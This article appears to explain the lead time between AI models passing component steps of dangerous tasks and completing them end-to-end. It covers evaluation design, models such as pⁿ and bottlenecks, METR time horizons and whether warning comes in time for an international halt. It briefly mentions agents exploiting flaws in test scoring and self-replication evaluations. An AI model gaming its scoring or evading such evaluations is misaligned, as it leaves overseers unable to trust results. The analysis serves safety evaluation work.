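# Lead time between component-task success and end-to-end dangerous capability

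## What the lead time is and how it is measured

Lead time is the interval between the date when AI systems can perform the separate steps of a dangerous task and the date when they can perform the whole task on their own. The tasks that worry governments most include breaking into a computer network, producing a biological weapon, doing AI research without human researchers, and copying a model onto new machines outside its developer's control. Models usually master the steps first. Their success on the steps can serve as a warning, but it gives governments little time to act if the lead time is short.

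The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test new models for dangerous capabilities. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, also run these tests. Much of the evidence on lead times comes from their results.

### Component tasks and end-to-end tasks

A component task tests one step or skill that a larger task requires. The end-to-end task is the whole job, done from the starting conditions to the final result without human help. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a model can prepare a small firm's annual accounts. Component tasks might include assigning one invoice to the correct account or finding a single error in a bank statement. For the end-to-end task, the examiner gives the model a year of unsorted receipts and access to the bank records, and checks only the finished accounts. A model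 may pass all the component tests and still fail the end-to-end task, since a small error in March can make the December balance wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a similar case in biology. Models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from online databases even when the instructions did not name the sequences. They still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. For example, they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

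Evaluators begin with components partly because the full test may be impossible to run. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) ranks tests for one danger, a model that coaches a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment would give novices some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run it because it would produce real weapons, and recruiting the participants and letting them work would also take a long time. A more practical version uses a harmless substitute but keeps the hardest laboratory steps. Evaluators can also have a human expert stand in for the model while novices work, then use the transcripts to identify the hardest steps and develop automated tests. The lowest-ranked tests, plain questions about chemistry and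 biology, were the most common kind in 2024.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise cites ethics and cost as reasons for testing on stand-in tasks, and prefers scores that register gradual improvement to pass or fail results. Another advantage of component tests is that they can show such improvement early, since component scores may climb while model after model scores zero on the full test.

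*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) treats easy-to-run tests as prerequisites, so a model that fails one probably lacks the dangerous capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that passes such a test is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is far from helping a novice build a weapon. The lead time therefore starts when a model succeeds at the component task, but its length is unknown.

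Safety plans nonetheless depend on the length of the lead time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that developers' plans assume a gap, in time and in computing power, wide enough for evaluators to notice the early capability and stop before the dangerous one appears. They see no method for predicting the size of the gap, or even whether it exists. Their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), describes how the assumption can fail. The gap may be narrower than expected, so that the dangerous capability appears before the next scheduled test. Both capabilities may also appear at once, without any warning, perhaps because a single underlying improvement produced both.

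Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical capability before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the "safety buffer" looks too thin, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds. The size of such a buffer is in effect a guess about the lead time, and past cases are the best available way to check it.

### Two events and two thresholds

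To measure a lead time one has to fix two events. Let *a* be a stated level of success on the component tasks and *b* a stated level of success on the end-to-end task. The lead time is then

The lead time, L(a, b), is the date when a model first reaches *b* on the whole task minus the date when a model first reaches *a* on the components.

The starting level *a* might be the first solve of any component, a 50% success rate across the components, or near-certain success on all of them. For software work, evaluators often state the level as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can finish. The choice of level can move the start of the lead time by years. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best models of late 2023 succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level cyber tasks, and the best models of 2025 succeeded on about half. On these tasks, the lead time starts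 by the end of 2023 if it is measured from the first successes, but not until 2025 if it is measured from a 50% success rate.

The end of the interval is also a choice. It can be the first full completion in a test, reliable completion (say, four attempts in five), or the first confirmed use in the real world. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that evaluators could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes might still fail outside the laboratory. Because no practical test would remain to settle this, Karnofsky argues that one should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability, and act on that assumption.

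The right stopping point also depends on the danger. A model that succeeds once in twenty attempts is already a serious concern if an attacker can try a hundred times with little effort or risk, but reliability matters more when one failed attempt would expose the attacker.

A hypothetical timeline shows how much the thresholds matter. A developer releases five models. Evaluators test each model on the ten steps of a dangerous task, then test it twenty times on the whole task.

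| Model | Month of release | Average success on a single step | Full completions in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | one step solved, once | 0 |
| B | 6 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 11 | 75% | 1 |
| D | 16 | 90% | 7 |
| E | 22 | 98% | 16 |

The lead time is 16 months, from month 6 to month 22, if it starts at 50% success on the steps and ends when the whole task is completed in four of five attempts. If it ends at the first full completion instead, it is 5 months. Starting at 90% success on the steps and ending at the first full completion gives minus 5 months, because model C completes the whole task before the 90% threshold is reached. A stricter starting threshold can only shorten the lead time or leave it unchanged, while a stricter stopping threshold can only lengthen it or leave it unchanged.

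The 5-month figure is also fragile because it depends on a single success. If model C's true success rate is 5%, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. Evaluators would then date the first completion to model D and report a lead time twice as long.

For these reasons, a lead time is hard to interpret unless its thresholds are reported with it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) similarly argues that all early-warning claims should define the event in absolute terms and state how far ahead the warning came, as well as how well it correlated with the event. No one has yet shown that the paper's forecasting method works on frontier models, partly because most of the capabilities of concern have no known precursor.

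### Months, model generations and censored cases

Diplomats measure the lead time in months, but evaluators often have better reason to measure it in model generations. A generation is one step between successive frontier releases by the same developer, such as GPT-5.6 to GPT-6. Outsiders can usually test a capability only when a developer releases a model or grants early access to one, so the release schedule limits how precisely they can date it. In the invented timeline, the 5-month lead time is one generation, from B to C. Had the developer skipped model B, evaluators would have seen a single solved step in one model and a complete run in the next. If developers release models faster, a lead time of two generations lasts fewer months.

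A case is censored when nobody has publicly observed the end-to-end success, so only a minimum lead time is known. The term comes from medical statistics, where a patient who is still alive when a study closes, six years after joining it, is known only to have survived at least six years.

The UK AI Security Institute tested models on 11 simplified tasks that require skills a model would need to copy itself. The best model of early 2023 scored under 5%, and by summer 2025 two models scored over 60%. When it published these results, the institute still judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. On that evidence, the lead time between a 60% score and self-replication in real conditions was at least a few months, with no known upper limit.

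Leaving out censored cases, where end-to-end success has not yet been publicly observed, makes the average lead time too short, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be still open. But treating those cases as proof of a lasting barrier overstates the lead time. A developer or an intelligence service may also have seen end-to-end success and not disclosed it.

### Errors from mismatched tests

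The cleanest way to measure the lead time would be to split one end-to-end task into its steps, then give the whole task and the separate steps to the same models on the same day with the same tools. Few published results come close to this. More often, one group wrote the component test and another wrote the full test, say, two years later, so the difference between their dates reflects several factors at once.

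The measured lead time can depend on when the tests were built and how difficult they are. Nobody can record success on a full test before it exists, so part of an apparent lead time may be the time researchers took to build the test. If researchers chose easy steps for the component tests, or steps that the full task does not need, the interval reflects that choice as well as any real difficulty in joining the steps.

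The software around the model, its scaffolding, can matter more than either. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of memory errors in programs. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. With a 50% threshold, the weaker scaffolding would have delayed the start of the lead time until some later model.

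The date assigned to a score can also be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute plots each model at its original release date, but for some models from before 2025 it tested later versions. It warns that this may understate the pace of progress. If only the component scores are dated too early, the lead time appears to start too early and looks longer than it was.

Failures on the whole task can also be misleading, because a failed run may never have reached the skill in question. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a security exercise in which a model had to find a piece of information, carry out other steps, and then reuse the information. Many of the runs by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed before finding the information, which made the model seem bad at reusing it. A short hint raised the share of runs that found it to 95.4%, compared with 65.5% for an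 uninformative message of the same length. With the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint had the opposite effect, and many of the failures came later in the task. The step that holds models back can change from one generation to the next, so component tests built around the old obstacle may miss the new one.

### Usable lead time and the halt

Usable lead time is the lead time minus the delay before government decision-makers learn of the component success. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that there are no real-time indicators to warn of rapid gains, and that AI companies own much of the most telling data on automated AI research, such as the share of code that AI agents write.

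The usable lead time has to be long enough to put a halt in place, meaning an internationally agreed and enforced stop to frontier AI training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes one version, in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the ban, and verify one another's compliance. Existing models stay in use. A halt goes further than "pacing the frontier", which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as moderating when developers reach a given capability level.

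A halt has to take effect before anyone trains the dangerous model. Barnett argues that training may take 10,000 chips or more but a handful can run the trained model, and that no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt by treaty, sets the same deadline. The deadline therefore falls before the model's release, the date that most measurements use.

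Writing L for the lead time, D for the detection delay, N for the time to negotiate a halt and E for the time to put it into force, the lead time is long enough only if

L − D ≥ N + E.

States agree on a conditional halt in advance, and it takes effect when a designated body makes a defined finding, called the trigger. If they finish negotiating before the trigger, N drops out and the condition becomes L − D ≥ E, where E now includes the time to confirm the finding. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes an arrangement of this kind, in which both countries would have to slow or pause specified work when agreed warning signs appear, before a dangerous capability arrives. Scholefield and colleagues would give a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to order a pause.

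*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar subtraction for a pause already in force. It defines a country's response window as the time a cheating rival needs to catch up, minus the delay in responding. In its illustrative model, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over the first two years of a pause because computing power keeps growing, so the response window can shrink even while every country complies.

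Suppose that in the invented timeline decision-makers hear of model B's results after 3 months, negotiation takes 6 months and enforcement takes 4. If the end point is reliable completion, they have 13 usable months, which is enough for the 10 that a halt requires. If the end point is the first full completion, they have only 2, too few even for a conditional halt.

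## How success on single steps turns into success on the whole task

The length of the lead time depends on how success on single steps combines into success on the whole task. In the simplest model, a task has *n* steps, a system succeeds at each with the same probability *p*, the failures are independent, and any one failure ruins the task. The chance *P* of completing the task is then

P = pⁿ.

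*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to calculate how long a task can get before the chance of success falls below a chosen level *s*. The limit is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right. A system that gets 99% of steps right has a less than even chance of finishing once a task reaches 69 steps.

The table gives the chance of finishing a task for three task lengths. One of them, 32 steps, is the length of a simulated network attack discussed below.

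| Success on each step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 43% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| 0.98 | 85% | 52% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 72% | 53% |

Most of the rise in whole-task success happens when component scores are already close to their maximum. When the step score rises 8 points, from 0.90 to 0.98, success on the 32-step task rises 49 points. Sinha and colleagues therefore warn that progress can appear to be slowing on short tests while the length of task a model can finish is growing fast.

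The lead time is easier to calculate from error rates than from success rates. Going from 0.90 to 0.98 cuts the error rate fivefold, from 10% to 2%, which is about 2.3 halvings (log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3). If the error rate halves every *h* months, the lead time is about 2.3*h* months, or about 16 months when *h* is seven and 9 when *h* is four.

The lead time also depends on the success rate required for the whole task. Completing the 32-step task four times in five requires 99.3% success per step. Getting there from 90% takes 3.8 halvings of the error rate, or 27 months if errors halve every seven months. An attacker who can keep trying needs a much lower success rate per step. At 90%, twenty independent attempts already give an even chance of at least one full success, so there is almost no lead time before a first completion. Doubling the number of steps lengthens the lead time by only about one halving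 period, because each step then needs about half the error rate.

### One missing skill

The bottleneck model drops the assumption that all steps are equally hard. Suppose a system performs 31 of the 32 steps perfectly and cannot do the remaining one at all. Its average step score is 96.9%, but it never completes the task. A system that scored 96.9% on every step would complete the task 36% of the time.

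The two models predict different kinds of warning. If pⁿ holds, whole-task success starts to rise early, and evaluators can use the rate at which errors fall to estimate when it will reach a dangerous level. With a bottleneck, whole-task success stays at zero however much the other steps improve, then jumps to the level those steps allow once the AI gains the missing skill. Only a test of that skill gives any warning, and evaluators may not know which skill it is. The lead time could be several years or less than one model generation. A person who supplied the missing step would also get the benefit of all the others at once.

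In the security exercise by Shao and colleagues, finding the needed information was close to a bottleneck, since Gemini 2.5 Flash generally completed the rest of the task once it had that information.

### Sudden jumps

Both models can produce a sudden jump in whole-task scores, so a jump alone does not show which one applies. The same ambiguity arose after the 2022 paper "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" reported that some abilities were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the mechanism, in which a model's underlying ability grows smoothly but the benchmark counts a success only above some threshold. The pⁿ model behaves this way, since a steady rise in *p* looks like a sudden jump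 if the benchmark scores only complete tasks. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that continuous scores removed the jump for some of the abilities in the 2022 paper.

Later experiments found jumps that the scoring method does not explain. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times on tasks such as adding long numbers, changing only the random starting point. At certain model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that learned the skill and one that did not. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. As model size increased, the share of runs that learned the skill mostly rose gradually, even where the typical result jumped.

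*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied language models with up to 410 million parameters, using ten random starting points for each size. The probability that a model assigned to the correct answer stayed very low during training and then rose abruptly. The timing of the rise varied from run to run, but it came earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with the model learning particular attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a model draws on. When the researchers copied these patterns into a version of the model saved just before the rise, most of the ability appeared.

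These models are far smaller than frontier systems. If frontier models behave similarly, when a missing skill appears will be partly random, and forecasters can use past trends to estimate its probability but not its date. Having more developers would also make the skill more likely to appear in at least one model. If five training runs each had an independent 20% chance of producing the skill, the chance that at least one did would be 67%.

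### Measured gaps between steps and wholes

*FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 6,000 jobs that it had to do by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each job had an average of about 23 automatic checks on the result. The model passed 89% of the individual checks, but only 21% of its attempts passed all of them. More than half of the failed attempts missed just one or two checks, often because of a small error such as a wrong value in one field.

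If the checks had failed independently, about 8% of attempts would have passed all of them. The actual share was more than twice that, which suggests that failures cluster in certain attempts. Part of the difference may come from jobs with fewer checks. Checks are also not quite the same as steps, because one mistake can cause several checks to fail.

The lead time is shorter when errors cluster in a few attempts, because more attempts are then free of errors for the same average score. In the extreme case, where all the checks in an attempt pass or fail together, an 89% score on the checks would mean 89% success on whole jobs, with hardly any lead time.

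*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that errors cluster strongly within runs. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 attempts by AI agents at software, computer-use and scientific tasks. In the software and computer-use runs, which had labels for every step, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong. Long runs therefore contain many errors that follow from a single early one, and estimating an agent's chance of finishing from its average error rate per step gives too low a figure.

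### Recovery from mistakes

The pⁿ model also assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that it repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do lasting damage. The chance of completing the task becomes

P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ.

In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without help from 66 of 201 errors on web tasks, about a third, usually within a few steps. If an agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time, its chance of finishing 32 steps is 3% without recovery, 11% if it repairs a third of its errors, and 34% if it repairs two thirds. A component test that scores only single steps would give the same result in all three cases.

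Recovery can therefore shorten the lead time even if component scores don't improve. Recovery rates also appear to differ between model generations. In *When to Intervene?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's error recovery rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than the older Claude 3.7's on the tasks used to compare them.

Rahman and colleagues give a less hopeful figure because they measure whether the agent eventually solves the whole task. After a first mistake, agents did so in only 30.5% of runs. Recovery depended largely on feedback from the environment. Software agents often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered when error messages or failing tests exposed them. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their mistakes but had less feedback to help them, and often stayed stuck. *ASIWorld* (2026) similarly found that most agents in a simulated survival game eventually recovered from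 explicit errors but overlooked details when nothing signalled a problem.

Evidence of an error helps only if the agent acts on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These figures are approximate because an AI model, Claude, labelled the errors.

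The lead time in one field may be a poor guide to the lead time in another. A broken program usually fails within seconds, but a mistake in a laboratory may stay hidden for days. Even with similar component scores, recovery would probably be harder in the laboratory and the lead time longer.

### Steps that grow harder inside longer tasks

A step may be harder inside a long task than on its own, even when the long task adds no new kind of difficulty. Sinha and colleagues tested this with simple arithmetic. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then supplied the words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made almost no mistakes on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 steps. Under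 pⁿ, that corresponds to about 95.5% success per step, well below its first-step accuracy.

Part of the decline came from the models' own errors. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes on later steps. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single response.

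Reasoning does not remove every such effect. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in three out of three attempts and put several of them into one prompt. The questions were unrelated, so an error on one could not lead to an error on the next. Claude Opus 5 still lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy per question when it received ten difficult science questions together. A drop from 99% to 92% per question would cut the chance of getting all ten right from 90% to 43%.

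The cause seems to be that models spend less reasoning on each question when there are more of them. In the typical fit across the models and datasets that Li and colleagues measured, models gave each question in a set of ten a little under 30% as much reasoning as they gave it alone. Performance fell most on questions that needed long reasoning, while sets that needed very little showed no clear loss. Different models also failed on largely different questions, so an evaluator cannot assume that a model's successor will have the same weak points.

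When steps get harder in this way, a component test overstates *p* within the whole task, so the lead time is longer than the pⁿ model predicts from the component score.

### Failure rates within a task

Real tasks seldom divide into equal steps, so analysts often measure a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. The error rate per step then becomes a failure rate per minute of human time, which statisticians call a hazard rate. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard rate could explain results from METR, a research organisation that had tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields. If the hazard rate is constant, each agent has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length then squares the agent's chance of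 success.

The half-life model gives a lead time between levels of reliability. It implies that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Assuming that time horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated at the time, Ord calculated that after agents reached 50% success on tasks of a given length, they would reach 80% in about one year, 90% in about two, and 99% in about four. Faster doubling would shorten these periods proportionally.

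In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the suggestion that the rate is constant. Another researcher had fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)ᵏ].

Here λ sets the scale, and *k* determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if *k* = 1, falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, which suggested that both became less likely to fail as they got further into a task. If so, agents would do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

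High reliability would also take longer to reach. With *k* = 0.6 and a seven-month doubling time, the wait between 50% and 99% success grows from a little under four years to almost six. But METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% time horizon 20 times as long. At the same doubling time, a factor of 20 takes about 30 months, so two curves that fit the available results about equally well can give dates that far apart for when agents will become 99% reliable at a given task.

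*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) proved that such curves cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a task, because long and short tasks are different tasks, and some are harder per minute than others. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes, and the failure rate within every task is constant. Agents would succeed on 75% of the 10-minute tasks, from which a single constant rate would predict about 5% success on 100-minute tasks. They would actually succeed on 47% of the 100-minute tasks, and nearly all of those successes would be on easy tasks. An analyst who did not know about the two kinds of task would wrongly conclude that the failure rate falls as agents work.

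Running each task several times helps to separate differences between tasks from changes within them. If some tasks nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail, the tasks themselves probably differ. But this method also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao proved that final results alone cannot show that this assumption is false if success falls with length in the expected way, because some model in which the opening steps are equally hard will always predict the same results.

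Under this assumption, METR's repeated runs show no evidence that the failure rate falls over the course of a task, and for several frontier models they suggest that it rises. The evidence for a rise is weaker in METR's newer data, where it disappears for all ten frontier models when the analysis includes only tasks whose length METR measured by timing people.

Zhao then tested the assumption directly, using a chain of simple calculations in which each answer fed into the next. The chain had a short version and one twice as long that began with the same steps. In the pilot experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to step 48. The success rate on the shared steps also fell in three further experiments, by as much as 31.5 percentage points in the one that used a second model, gpt-oss-20b.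 The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text) in the Qwen3-8B experiment that measured this.

The experiments tested two fairly small models on arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier agents. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate answer, its error rate fell back to about that of the short task. Scaffolding that divides a long task into short ones could therefore close part of the gap between component and end-to-end success without a new model, provided it can check each result before starting the next part.

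## Software tasks: turning time horizons into months

Expressing a lead time in months requires a measured rate of progress. Software has especially detailed measurements because METR has estimated time horizons for models going back to 2019. If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the difference in length between a component task and an end-to-end task can be converted into months.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

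*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon to express the ability of AI systems in human terms. METR has since kept the method but changed the tasks. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

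METR first finds out how long the tasks take people. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions as the AI agents, and asks them to work as quickly as possible, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no usable timings, it relies on an expert's estimate, which is the case for 29% of tasks according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

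Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring and correct the result. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each agent, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵝ].

The 50% time horizon is *h*, since the formula gives one half when *t* = *h*. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β), so a larger β brings the two horizons closer together.

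*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures correspond to a β of about 0.8. On tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, or about nine hours, the curve predicts 24% success.

The time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's even chance of success near its horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A lead time calculated from time horizons is therefore also an average over many tasks, and AI systems may master a particular dangerous task much earlier or later.

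### The doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the trend with more tasks. It gives a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days), for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 remained about seven months.

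Part of the change came from switching task suites. The old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. The new one lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. But progress had also sped up on the old suite. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

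*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, reports new results from a new suite that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months and says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

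### Converting task lengths into lead times

If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the time it takes to grow from the length of a component task to the length of the whole task is

lead time = log₂(length of whole / length of component) × *d*.

If a component takes a human expert one hour and the whole task takes the same expert 20 hours, the two are log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 doublings apart. At 3.6 months per doubling, the lead time is about 16 months. This estimate assumes that the same success rate applies to both tasks and that the doubling time stays constant.

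The formula also converts a difference in reliability into months. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.5 times its 80% horizon, or about 2.5 doublings. At the same rate, a later model should reach 80% success on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes about nine months after GPT-5 reached 50% on them.

The result depends heavily on which doubling time one uses.

| Doubling time | Models it describes | From 1 hour to 20 hours | From 50% to 80% success, starting with GPT-5 |
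|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | since 2019 | 30 months | 17 months |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 16 months | 9 months |

The lead time depends on the success thresholds chosen for the component and the whole task. From 50% success on the one-hour component to 80% success on the 20-hour task is 6.8 doublings, or about 24 months. From 80% on the component to 50% on the whole task is only 1.9 doublings, or about seven months.

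### Checking the two examples

METR's published horizons allow a rough check of the 16-month figure. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about one hour when METR introduced the method in March 2025. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon, at 12 hours, and by November 2026 models had reached about a working week. Models therefore passed 20 hours between 12 and 20 months after the first measurement. That range includes 16 months but excludes the 30 months implied by the slow long-run trend. This agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because METR estimated the doubling times partly from the same models.

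For GPT-5, the nine-month prediction pointed to May 2026. Figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5's release and still one doubling short of 2 hours 17 minutes. Adding 3.6 months for that doubling to Opus 4.6's February release date gives June 2026, a lead time of ten months rather than nine.

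November's results give an upper limit, but it is less certain. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, a 50% horizon of 40 hours means an 80% horizon of about four hours. In that case, a model had passed the mark within 15 months of GPT-5's release.

The comparison also mixes two task suites. On the suite METR adopted in January 2026, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes. An 80% horizon of that length is 1.6 doublings beyond Opus 4.6's, which moves the expected date to August 2026 and the lead time to a year.

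The result for an earlier model, OpenAI's o3, is less favourable and suggests that gains in reliability may take longer than the fastest doubling times imply. METR's original estimates from April 2025 put o3's time horizon at 1 hour 32 minutes for 50% success and 20 minutes for 80%. At 3.6 months per doubling, a later model should have reached 80% success on tasks of 1 hour 32 minutes after about eight months. After eleven months, Opus 4.6 was still below that level on METR's standard curve.

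### Uncertainty at the top of the range

The horizons of the best models are also the least certain, because few tasks are hard enough to test them. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months at the November rate, which is almost as long as the lead time in the 20-hour example.

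When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The November suite has longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of its human completion times are estimates.

Small changes in the analysis can also matter. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR's public tasks are excluded, a difference of nearly three months of progress. METR attributes the change to a few tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. The drop might also suggest that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised solutions to the research tasks responsible for most of the difference.

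The 80% horizon is particularly sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Those few failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by replacing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The change reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine and nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

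METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could as much as double the 80% horizons of recent models. Doubling would raise Opus 4.6's to about 2 hours 20 minutes, just above GPT-5's 50% horizon. Depending on the curve, the lead time in the GPT-5 example could therefore have ended in February 2026, after about six months, or several months later. The same uncertainty affects the o3 comparison. The hazard models discussed earlier raise a similar problem at 99% reliability. METR reports no horizon at that level because it would need many more short tasks to measure one.

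Doubling times are more stable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The data could not rule out that METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, in which case the true doubling time might differ.

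The conversion formula benefits from this stability because it uses the ratio of two task lengths. The ratio would not change if METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, but it would change if the errors were concentrated in the longest tasks. METR thinks its estimates for these tasks are likely to be too high, since the most extreme values in noisy data are often exaggerated. If a task estimated at 20 hours takes ten, the formula overstates the lead time by one doubling, or 3.6 months.

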